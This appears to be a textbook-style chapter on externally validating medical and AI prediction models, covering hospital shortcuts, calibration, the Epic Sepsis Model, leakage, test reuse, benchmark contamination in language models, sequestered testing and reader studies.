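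A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The cause was a difference in prevalence between the two training hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network could therefore raise its score by recognising the hospital, which doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one.

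When the two hospitals were scored separately, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, so it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Pooling the two hospitals had inflated the AUC to 0.931, because most of the comparisons behind that figure paired a diseased X-ray from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. Testers could have discovered this without external data by reporting each hospital's score separately.

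Zech and colleagues checked their explanation by building training sets in which only the prevalence at each hospital varied. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on the Indiana data as on the internal test. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal AUC rose, but performance on the Indiana data did not improve.

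Networks trained at a single hospital also performed worse when tested elsewhere. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither showed a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The NIH network's confidence interval there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which does not rule out a serious decline.

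Testers can also look for shortcuts by matching cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary internal test. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned mostly which patients doctors send to which scanner, and very little about fractures.

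### Two causes of a drop

When a model scores lower at a new hospital, the patients there may be harder or come in a different mix, or the relations that the model learned between its inputs and the disease may not hold there. The two causes can occur together. Suppose a detector finds obvious tumours more easily than subtle ones:

| Hospital | Obvious tumours found | Subtle tumours found | Share of tumours that are obvious | Overall sensitivity |
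|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Hospital A | 95% | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| Hospital B | 85% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

To separate the causes, testers can reweight the results so that 80% of the tumours at each hospital count as obvious. Sensitivity at Hospital A then rises from 80% to 90%, so the mix of patients explains the whole drop. At Hospital B it rises from 70% to 80%, so the mix explains 10 of the 20 lost points, and the model's poorer detection of both obvious and less obvious tumours explains the rest. Sensitivity for Hospital A's actual patients is still 80%, but the hospital has no reason to think the model is broken.

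AUC also depends on the mix of patients, because similar patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so the mix accounted for about a third of the drop. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients.

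Real patients differ in many ways at once, so testers can't always sort them into two groups. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, measure similarity with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. After training on development patients, it rebuilds familiar kinds of patient accurately and unfamiliar kinds poorly. The size of the error therefore indicates how unusual a patient is. Each external patient then gets a weight:

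weight = similarity to the development patients / similarity to the external patients

When a model scores worse at an external hospital than at the hospitals where it was developed, researchers can recalculate the external score, giving more weight to patients who are typical of the development hospitals but rare at the external one. If the weighted score matches the internal score, the mix of patients probably caused the drop. If it is still worse, the model may have overfitted, learning accidents of its training data, or the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome may have changed.

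One study compared internal and external performance, before and after weighting, in 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who received a new heart valve through a catheter. Each hospital in turn served as the external site for a model that was built on the other four and predicted death within 30 days. The performance measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better. Internal and external scores differed when hospitals 1, 3, 4 or 5 were the external site. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared for hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but persisted for hospital 5.

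Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that similar patients had different risks at hospital 5. After weighting, its death rate was still 2.8%, against 3.4% at the other four hospitals. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths, so its death rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The Brier score also depends on the death rate. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of about 0.033 where 3.4% of patients die and 0.026 where 2.7% die, so two hospitals can have different scores even if the model is equally informative at both.

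Within each of the five external hospitals, the model did markedly worse on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones. At hospital 4, the error rose sharply only in the least familiar tenth of patients. A hospital could withhold predictions for such patients, but it would then need another way to assess them.

The method is practical because a developer can give testers the trained autoencoder instead of confidential patient records. But weighting can't help if the external data contain almost nobody like the development patients, and it can't correct for unrecorded differences. There is also no natural cutoff between "similar" and "dissimilar".

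### How large the drops are

In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review known as RAISE, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) examined 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Only 77 allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results. Performance was 6% lower on average in the external tests, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. The average combines different measures, such as AUC and the overlap between outlines. It may also understate the fall, because researchers are less likely to publish failures.

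Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed external tests of radiology models in 2022. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, cite them as showing that almost all models did worse outside their original data. Both reviews are now out of date as descriptions of the technology. They are still a good reason to expect some decline from a current product, but not to expect a 6% decline.

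### Prediction intervals

A hospital needs to know how far its own result could be from the average. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its complications. In the nine studies with external validation, the average sensitivity was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.96 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.32 to 0.99. The average was probably good, but a model's sensitivity in a new study could plausibly be low enough to miss about two-thirds of the patients who have the condition.

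Analysts usually calculate both intervals on the log-odds scale and convert them back:

confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of true performance between studies, and t is a multiplier, a little over 2 when there are few studies. Adding studies reduces SE and narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce τ, so the prediction interval stays wide if true performance varies.

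The nine lupus studies tested different models on three different tasks. Their prediction interval therefore mixes differences between models with differences between hospitals, and it doesn't show that any one model's sensitivity would range from 0.32 to 0.99. For that, researchers have to test the same model in many places. Riley and colleagues give two examples, a model for diagnosing deep-vein clots and QRISK2, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk:

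| What researchers tested | Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different lupus models in nine studies | Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.32 to 0.99 |
| One clot model in 12 studies | Predicted cases divided by actual cases | 1.02 | 0.79 to 1.32 | 0.38 to 2.72 |
| QRISK2 in 364 general practices | AUC | 0.83 | 0.826 to 0.833 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

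On average, the clot model predicted almost exactly the right number of cases, but in a new population it might predict anywhere from 38% to nearly three times the actual number. QRISK2's AUC also varied between practices, but even the lower end of its prediction interval is respectable. A developer could reasonably claim that QRISK2 ranks patients fairly well in a new British practice. The clot model's results don't support a similar claim about the accuracy of its predicted risks.

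### Calibration in a new population

The clot model's problem was calibration, which researchers can describe with an equation that they fit to the external data:

logit(p) = a + b × logit(p̂)

Here p̂ is the predicted risk, p is the actual risk among patients with that prediction, and logit means the log-odds. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is 1 and a is negative, the predicted risks are too high. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, often because of overfitting. For example, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%.

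Suppose a model has b = 1 and a = −0.81 at a new hospital. Its predictions are then about twice as high as they should be for most patients:

| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 23% |

If a model predicts twice the actual risk for every patient, the order of the patients is unchanged, and so is the AUC. But a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat many people whose actual risk is only about 5%.

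The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, worsened over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the prediction was 2.7 times the actual death rate. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without any systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

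Hospitals can often repair calibration by estimating a and b from their own patients and correcting each prediction with the equation. This correction doesn't improve the ranking, and it requires enough outcomes. A common rule of thumb for external validation is at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, such as those who died. Many researchers don't check calibration. Riley and colleagues cite a review in which 68% of external validation studies from 2010 didn't report it, and Wang and colleagues found that none of their 29 lupus studies did.

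### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health record vendor, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that a 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63. In that study, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven in eight of its positive results were wrong (a positive predictive value of 12%). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors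 order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

Those results are history for hospitals that use the second version, which Epic released in 2022, but more than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version did better at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, but its results still varied:

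| Health system | AUC of second version | Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The differences in AUC may partly reflect the mix of patients. Half of the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, and patients who go home that quickly are probably easy to distinguish from those with sepsis.

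The sensitivity calculation also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Each health system used a copy of the second version fine-tuned (trained further) on its own past patients. The study is therefore closer to four temporal validations of local models than to a geographical validation of one fixed model. It gives a fifth health system some reason to expect good results after local fine-tuning, but not without it. The study also can't separate the improvement due to the new algorithm from that due to fine-tuning.

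### Whether local validation is enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can finally validate a prediction model, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Even tens of successful external tests couldn't guarantee that a model will work in the next hospital. They therefore want more external studies to show how much performance varies, and a local test before each hospital starts using a model.

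Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation with "recurring local validation". They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. Companies also sell models to so many hospitals that a few datasets can't represent them all. Youssef and colleagues doubt that models should generalise at all if they use information about how a hospital works, such as when its staff order tests, and they would ask how such a model could predict readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

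Under this proposal, a hospital first tests the model on its past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", where staff don't see the output, and compares the predictions with what happens to the patients. The hospital can fine-tune the model on these results before using it, and repeats the tests at intervals after deployment. Epic's move to local fine-tuning fits this approach.

The main objection is that buyers need evidence before they have any local results. A hospital choosing among ten products can't easily install all of them in silent mode. External results can help it reject the weak ones. Collins and colleagues argue that each good result in a new setting makes success elsewhere more likely, though never certain.

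Some hospitals also have too few cases to validate a model alone. The largest of the five Dutch heart-valve centres had 2,672 patients over 11 years, of whom about 75 died. That is below the usual minimum of 100 deaths, and by the end of that period many of the records would have been out of date. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in about a year. Local validation alone may therefore be practical for common conditions in large hospitals, but for rare outcomes hospitals have to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues make a strong case for adding local tests, but a weaker one for dropping external tests.

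### External tests for models trained on the internet

An external test has to use material that is new to the model. If the model was trained on much of the internet, data from another country doesn't necessarily qualify. For example, if a hospital in Brazil has published its case reports online, the model may have been trained on them. Testers can get new material in roughly three ways.

Evaluators can test a model on material that first appeared after the developer finished collecting training data, such as a new exam or a set of bug reports. This resembles temporal validation, and a good result supports the claim that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind of task. But an exam board may reuse old questions, and the material stops being "later" when the developer trains a new version on more recent data.

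External test datasets can contain private material, such as a company's unpublished code or a hospital's records. Testing on this material resembles geographical validation, or local validation if the company or hospital plans to use the model itself. It gives the most direct evidence for that organisation, but outsiders usually can't inspect the test, and a model that succeeds on one company's code may not succeed on another's.

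An independent party can also write new tasks, much as researchers re-created the test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. This can reveal whether a good score depended on the original authors' habits, such as always making the longest answer the correct one. It also prevents a developer who wants a high score from choosing the tasks. New tasks don't automatically support a broader claim, though. A good result on another set of exam questions is still evidence about exam questions. To support a claim about office work, the new tasks would have to resemble office work, which is closer to domain validation.

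If a model scores 90% on an old exam and 80% on a new one, the new exam may be harder, or the model may have relied on something specific to the old one. Giving both exams to people helps distinguish these explanations. If their average also falls by 10 points, greater difficulty is a plausible explanation, but if it stays the same, difficulty is less likely to be the cause. Since questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for language models, testers can also use an older model whose training ended before either exam appeared. If its score holds steady while the newer model's score falls, the newer model's result on the old exam probably overstated its ability.

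## Keeping test data unseen

Test cases show how a model handles new cases only if they are new to both the model and its developers. A test set can stop being new through leakage, reuse or contamination. Leakage is a mistake in collecting or preparing data that gives the model information it wouldn't have about a real new case, such as a clue to the answer. Reuse means that developers test many versions on the same cases and keep whichever scores best, so their choice fits those cases even if no version was trained on them. Contamination means that test questions or their answers appear in the text used to train a language model.

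### Leakage

Suppose researchers randomly split a collection of chest X-rays into a training set and a test set, and a fifth of the test X-rays show patients who also have an X-ray in the training set. If the model recognises those patients and classifies all their X-rays correctly, but only 75% of the others, it will score 80% on the test set. It would score 75% at a hospital where every patient is new.

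Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort such errors into eight types. The hypertension, tissue and autism examples below come from studies they discuss, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test the model on its own training cases |
| Preparing training and test data together | Researchers copy rare cases to balance the data and then split it, so copies of one case end up on both sides |
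| Choosing inputs with the test data | Out of 20,000 genes, researchers keep the 50 that best predict disease in all patients, including the test patients |
| Duplicates | Researchers merge two public collections that contain some of the same images |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model "predicts" hypertension from the use of drugs for hypertension |
| Information from the future | Researchers train a model on events up to 2020 and test it on events from 2015 |
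| Related cases | Tissue images from the same patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test set | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Kapoor and Narayanan call the last type sampling bias, which includes selection bias. Earlier work didn't count sampling bias as leakage, so their definition is unusually broad.

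Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 scientific fields, that had identified errors in research using machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and together they found 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the papers weren't a sample of all research. The share of papers affected ranged from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to 39 of 50 in a radiology review and all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

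Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of them compared complex machine-learning models with logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and reported that the complex models did better. In one of the four, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better than logistic regression. The code matters because readers couldn't have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

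Researchers can prevent most leakage by splitting the data before doing anything else. They should keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split, put later cases in the test set if the model is meant to predict the future, and fit every preprocessing step on the training data alone. Illegitimate inputs are harder to prevent, because spotting them requires knowing what information a doctor would have at the time of prediction.

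### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on the same 400 cases. The standard error of each score is 2 points, so some versions will be lucky. The best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average, but on new cases it will still get 80% right. In general:

expected inflation ≈ SE × √(1 − r) × m

Here m is the average maximum of as many random draws from a standard normal distribution as there are versions, and r is the correlation between the versions' scores. With r = 0, the best version's expected score is:

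| Versions tried | m | Best score on 400 cases | Best score on 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% | 81.0% |

When several versions of a model are scored on the same test data, the best score tends to be inflated because it was selected for being the highest. Real versions share many mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between their scores (r) is 0.75, the inflation is half what it would be for uncorrelated scores. An ordinary confidence interval around the best score doesn't account for the selection.

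The score can rise much faster if developers use each result to design the next version. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an extreme case, the "boosting attack" of Blum and Hardt. In a simple form of it, someone submits 100 sets of random answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They reverse every set that scores below 50%, then take a majority vote across all 100 sets on each question. The vote will score about 60% on those questions, although it would score 50% on any others.

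Developers don't normally behave like this, and the evidence on ordinary reuse is mixed but mostly reassuring. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) noted that contestants' scores on the competition site Kaggle often fell when the organisers switched from the reused test set to a fresh one. However, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting of this kind.

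*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained 36,000 small models on five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, in each run. They compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a validation set, which consists of separate cases reserved for tuning. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the same version won on both sets in nearly half of the runs. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the variation from rerunning the experiment with different data and random seeds. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

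Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it and reports it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but much less so for claiming that a device has at least 90% sensitivity, because that claim depends on the score itself. Selection always pushes the score up, so its effect doesn't average out over repeated runs as random variation does. Thirty attempts are also far fewer than a research field makes on a popular benchmark.

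### The FDA's controls on reuse

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old one only for tuning. Medical cases with a reliable reference standard are expensive, so algorithm makers want to use them more than once. The FDA discourages this if the maker has retrained the algorithm since the last test or has a new one. If only the display has changed, such as the kind of mark on the image, it may be enough to have new readers who don't know the earlier results read the same cases.

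A maker who wants to reuse cases should draw each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing, so that no two tests contain quite the same cases. The FDA recommends setting a small fixed limit on how often any case can be used and removing cases from outdated scanners. A "firewall" separates the assessment team from everyone else, especially the algorithm's developers. The developers see a summary of the results, such as a sensitivity of 87%, but never the test images or the results for individual cases, such as which polyps the device missed.

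The maker also keeps a log of who used the data, under what conditions and with what result. The log is part of an audit trail that covers tests the maker never reported to the FDA. Without a record of those tests, a reviewer couldn't tell whether a score came from the only version tested or the best of 20.

Finally, the maker should report results separately for cases from earlier tests and for new cases. Suppose a device finds 91% of 300 polyps from earlier tests and 84% of 300 new ones. The overall figure of 87.5% does not show this gap of 7 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12). The gap suggests that the developers have tuned the device to the old cases. The new cases could also be harder, but drawing both groups at random from one database makes that less likely. With only 50 polyps in each group, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

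### Re-creating the ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that some of the apparent progress came from reusing those photographs. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The classifiers are long outdated, but the experiment is still a good guide to interpreting a drop in scores.

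Recht and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr, which the original ImageNet project also used, and from about the same years. Paid workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object, as in the original project. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency. They sampled ten images for each of 1,000 kinds of object, matching the selection frequencies of the original images.

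Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance explains about 1 point at most, so either the old scores were inflated or the new images were harder. If reuse had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. In fact they lost slightly less. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points and the best model 10.7. The ranking barely changed, and the scores closely followed a line:

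new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

An improvement of 10 points on the old test therefore corresponded to about 11 on the new one.

Recht and colleagues blamed the images instead, and had direct evidence that small differences in selection mattered. They built two further test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more of the workers had selected:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
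|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest for each kind of object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) largely explained why the matched images were so much harder than the originals. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. Flickr's unfiltered photographs included many unclear ones, and an unclear photograph that its ten workers happened to select often could pass as a match for a clear original. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85% for the original test and 81% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

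Reuse of the test set may account for some of that remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't exclude overfitting that raised every model's score on the original test set by about the same number of points. Detecting it would have required the original builders to draw two test sets at random from one pool and keep one hidden for years.

### Contamination in language models

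The ImageNet classifiers had not trained on the test photographs. A language model may well have trained on the test questions, because people copy public benchmarks onto websites, forums and code repositories. Testers have several ways to detect this:

| Method | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | Look for long runs of words that match a test question, or for passages with a similar meaning | Word matching misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders rarely have the data |
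| Verbatim recall | Give the model the start of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word | The model may remember an answer but not the wording, or its developer may have trained it not to recite text |
| Cutoff date | Compare scores on questions from before and after the training data ended | New questions may repeat old ones, and a change in difficulty can hide the effect or imitate it |
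| Parallel test | Write new questions of the same kind and compare scores | A model that trained on close variants may do well on both sets, and the new set may differ in difficulty |

A positive result from a contamination test can be misleading too. A model might complete a question word for word because the question quotes a famous speech, and a match in the training data doesn't mean the model learned the answer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a related method that compares scores across benchmarks to look for inflation after a benchmark's release. Such inflation could come from contamination or from developers training their models on that type of task.

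Counts of contaminated questions are often alarming. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3, and over 16% of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, for Llama 2. The effect on scores is usually much smaller, because a model would have got many of those questions right anyway:

inflation = share contaminated × (accuracy on those questions − accuracy without contamination)

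If 14% of questions are contaminated and a model would otherwise score 75% on them, answering them all correctly raises its total score by only 3.5 points. A model that would otherwise score 90% on them can gain at most 1.4 points.

Published estimates are about this size. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions and estimated gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. The figures for single subjects mean little because the sample covered 57 subjects. The 66.7% for philosophy, for example, is probably six questions out of nine. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that most scores changed by less than 2.5 points when overlapping questions were removed from the tests, though developers have an interest in finding little contamination.

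*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) has the best check on its own method, which it first tried on 74 models whose contamination was known. These were all versions of a Llama 2 model trained further on one benchmark. Some had seen the real test questions, some had seen paraphrases, and a control group had seen only the legitimate training questions. The paper then applied the method to 47 publicly released models and found that contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their order. The exceptions were detectable.

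These studies used older models or older benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Reddy's models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the estimates may not hold for GPT-6 Astra. Like the work on reuse, the studies suggest that a public benchmark is a safer basis for claiming that one model is better than another than for claiming that a model gets 90% of such questions right.

### Sequestered testing

The surest protection is to keep the test data away from developers. In sequestered testing, an independent body holds the data and runs the models itself. NIST launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Data providers give NIST a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which must work with NIST's interface. NIST treats the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information,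 a US government category for sensitive material, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

The first three tasks all require a model to interpret images:

| Task | Number of trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example model's score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify charts of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
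| Judge whether software has correctly identified variants in a region of the human genome | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, an unnamed "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genome task was 0.561, worse than the 0.5 that a program would get by always giving the same answer (error rates of 0% and 100%). The programme has therefore shown that its procedure works, but not yet how well leading models perform. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, and cautions in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

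Sequestering test data doesn't prevent developers from reusing it. A developer who submits 20 versions and sees 20 scores can still pick the version that scored best by chance. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the programme posts results for every submitted system, which at least lets readers count the attempts.

Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, which matters because OpenAI and Epoch AI found many faults in well-known benchmarks. The organisation that holds the data could publish a random sample of questions and retire them from the test. If outside experts checked 100 of them and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate in the rest below about 3%. The organisation could also let a few auditors read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement.

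To test a hosted model, which runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the developer the questions, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private games. The answers stay hidden, but the developer's staff could work them out and train the next model on them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the tester can't easily verify that the developer complies. If the tester runs the model on its own machines instead, the developer has to hand over the model, which is one of its most valuable assets.

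Testers can at least make misuse detectable by splitting the hidden questions at random into two halves and sending a developer only one. They would then test the developer's next model on both halves. A clearly higher score on the half the developer had already received would be strong evidence of contamination, because random splitting rules out the systematic difference in difficulty that complicated the ImageNet result. The drawback is that this test reveals the second half to the developer.

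## Comparing models with clinicians in reader studies

A model's sensitivity of 87% on properly hidden cases is hard for a hospital to interpret if it doesn't know how its own clinicians would do on them. Researchers measure clinicians' performance with a reader study, in which clinicians (readers) interpret a fixed set of cases. Such a study can show whether the model alone does as well as clinicians, or whether clinicians do better when they can see its output.

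### Two questions with separate answers

Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. Model A finds the same 80 and 5 more. Model B finds only 60, but these include 15 of the 20 that the radiologist misses. If she accepts two-thirds of a model's correct marks on cancers she had missed, she will find about 83 with A's help and 90 with B's. So a model can perform worse than clinicians and still help them, and its usefulness as an assistant doesn't show that it could safely work alone.

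The benefit also depends on how clinicians respond to the device's marks, since they may dismiss correct ones or follow wrong ones. According to the FDA, clinicians' performance can vary with the number, size and shape of the marks, when they appear, and whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the device is designed to detect. Most of these factors don't affect standalone performance. For medical image analysers, US rules require evidence that the device improves readers' performance, even if it outperforms radiologists in a standalone test.

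Few studies test both whether a model helps clinicians and how it compares with them on its own. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review of external validation studies, found only five among 30 that did. In one of them, by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), radiologists' AUC rose by 0.02 when they had the model's help, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.002). The AUC of the model alone also differed from the radiologists' by 0.02, but this difference was much less certain (p = 0.33). These p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly plus or minus 0.013 for the first difference and 0.04 for the second. The study therefore gave good evidence that the model helped radiologists, but left open whether the model alone was better than, worse than or equal to them.

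One likely reason for the difference in precision is that each radiologist read both with and without help. A very good radiologist raises both averages, so differences in skill cancel out. When researchers compare the radiologists with a model, those differences remain, so the result depends on which radiologists took part.

### How an MRMC study works

The FDA recommends a multiple-reader multiple-case (MRMC) study to test whether a detection device helps clinicians. The study is designed to produce a result that also holds for readers and cases outside the study.

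The company first recruits readers who resemble the people who will use the device, because a few radiologists from one clinic may share habits that radiologists elsewhere don't have. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers and preferably more. With fewer, they would limit the claim to those particular readers. The company trains the readers to use the device and the rating scale, with practice scans that aren't in the test. The readers are not allowed to help set the right answers.

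In a fully crossed design, every reader interprets every scan both with and without the device. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with data from a comparison of two kinds of MRI scan for detecting tears in the wall of the aorta. A fully crossed study needed 8 readers and 134 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. A study in which each reader used only one kind of scan needed 20 readers and 135 cases. The FDA accepts other designs when full crossing isn't practical, such as when researchers follow patients through real care and can't have several clinicians assess each one.

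The order of reading should match how clinicians will use the device. If they will read a scan alone and then check the device's marks, a sequential design fits. The reader records an opinion without the device, sees the marks immediately afterwards and records a second opinion. Because the two readings are close together, the reader's mood and alertness hardly differ between them. However, the second reading gives the reader extra time with the scan, which could help even if the marks were useless. Readers may also be less careful at first because they know the marks are coming, which would exaggerate the device's benefit. To discourage this, the company can randomly choose some scans to be read only without the device, and tell the reader which ones only after the first opinion is recorded.

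If the marks will be visible from the start, a cross-over design fits better:

| Scans | First session | Second session, at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 scans, chosen at random) | Without the device | With the device |
| Group B (the other 100) | With the device | Without the device |

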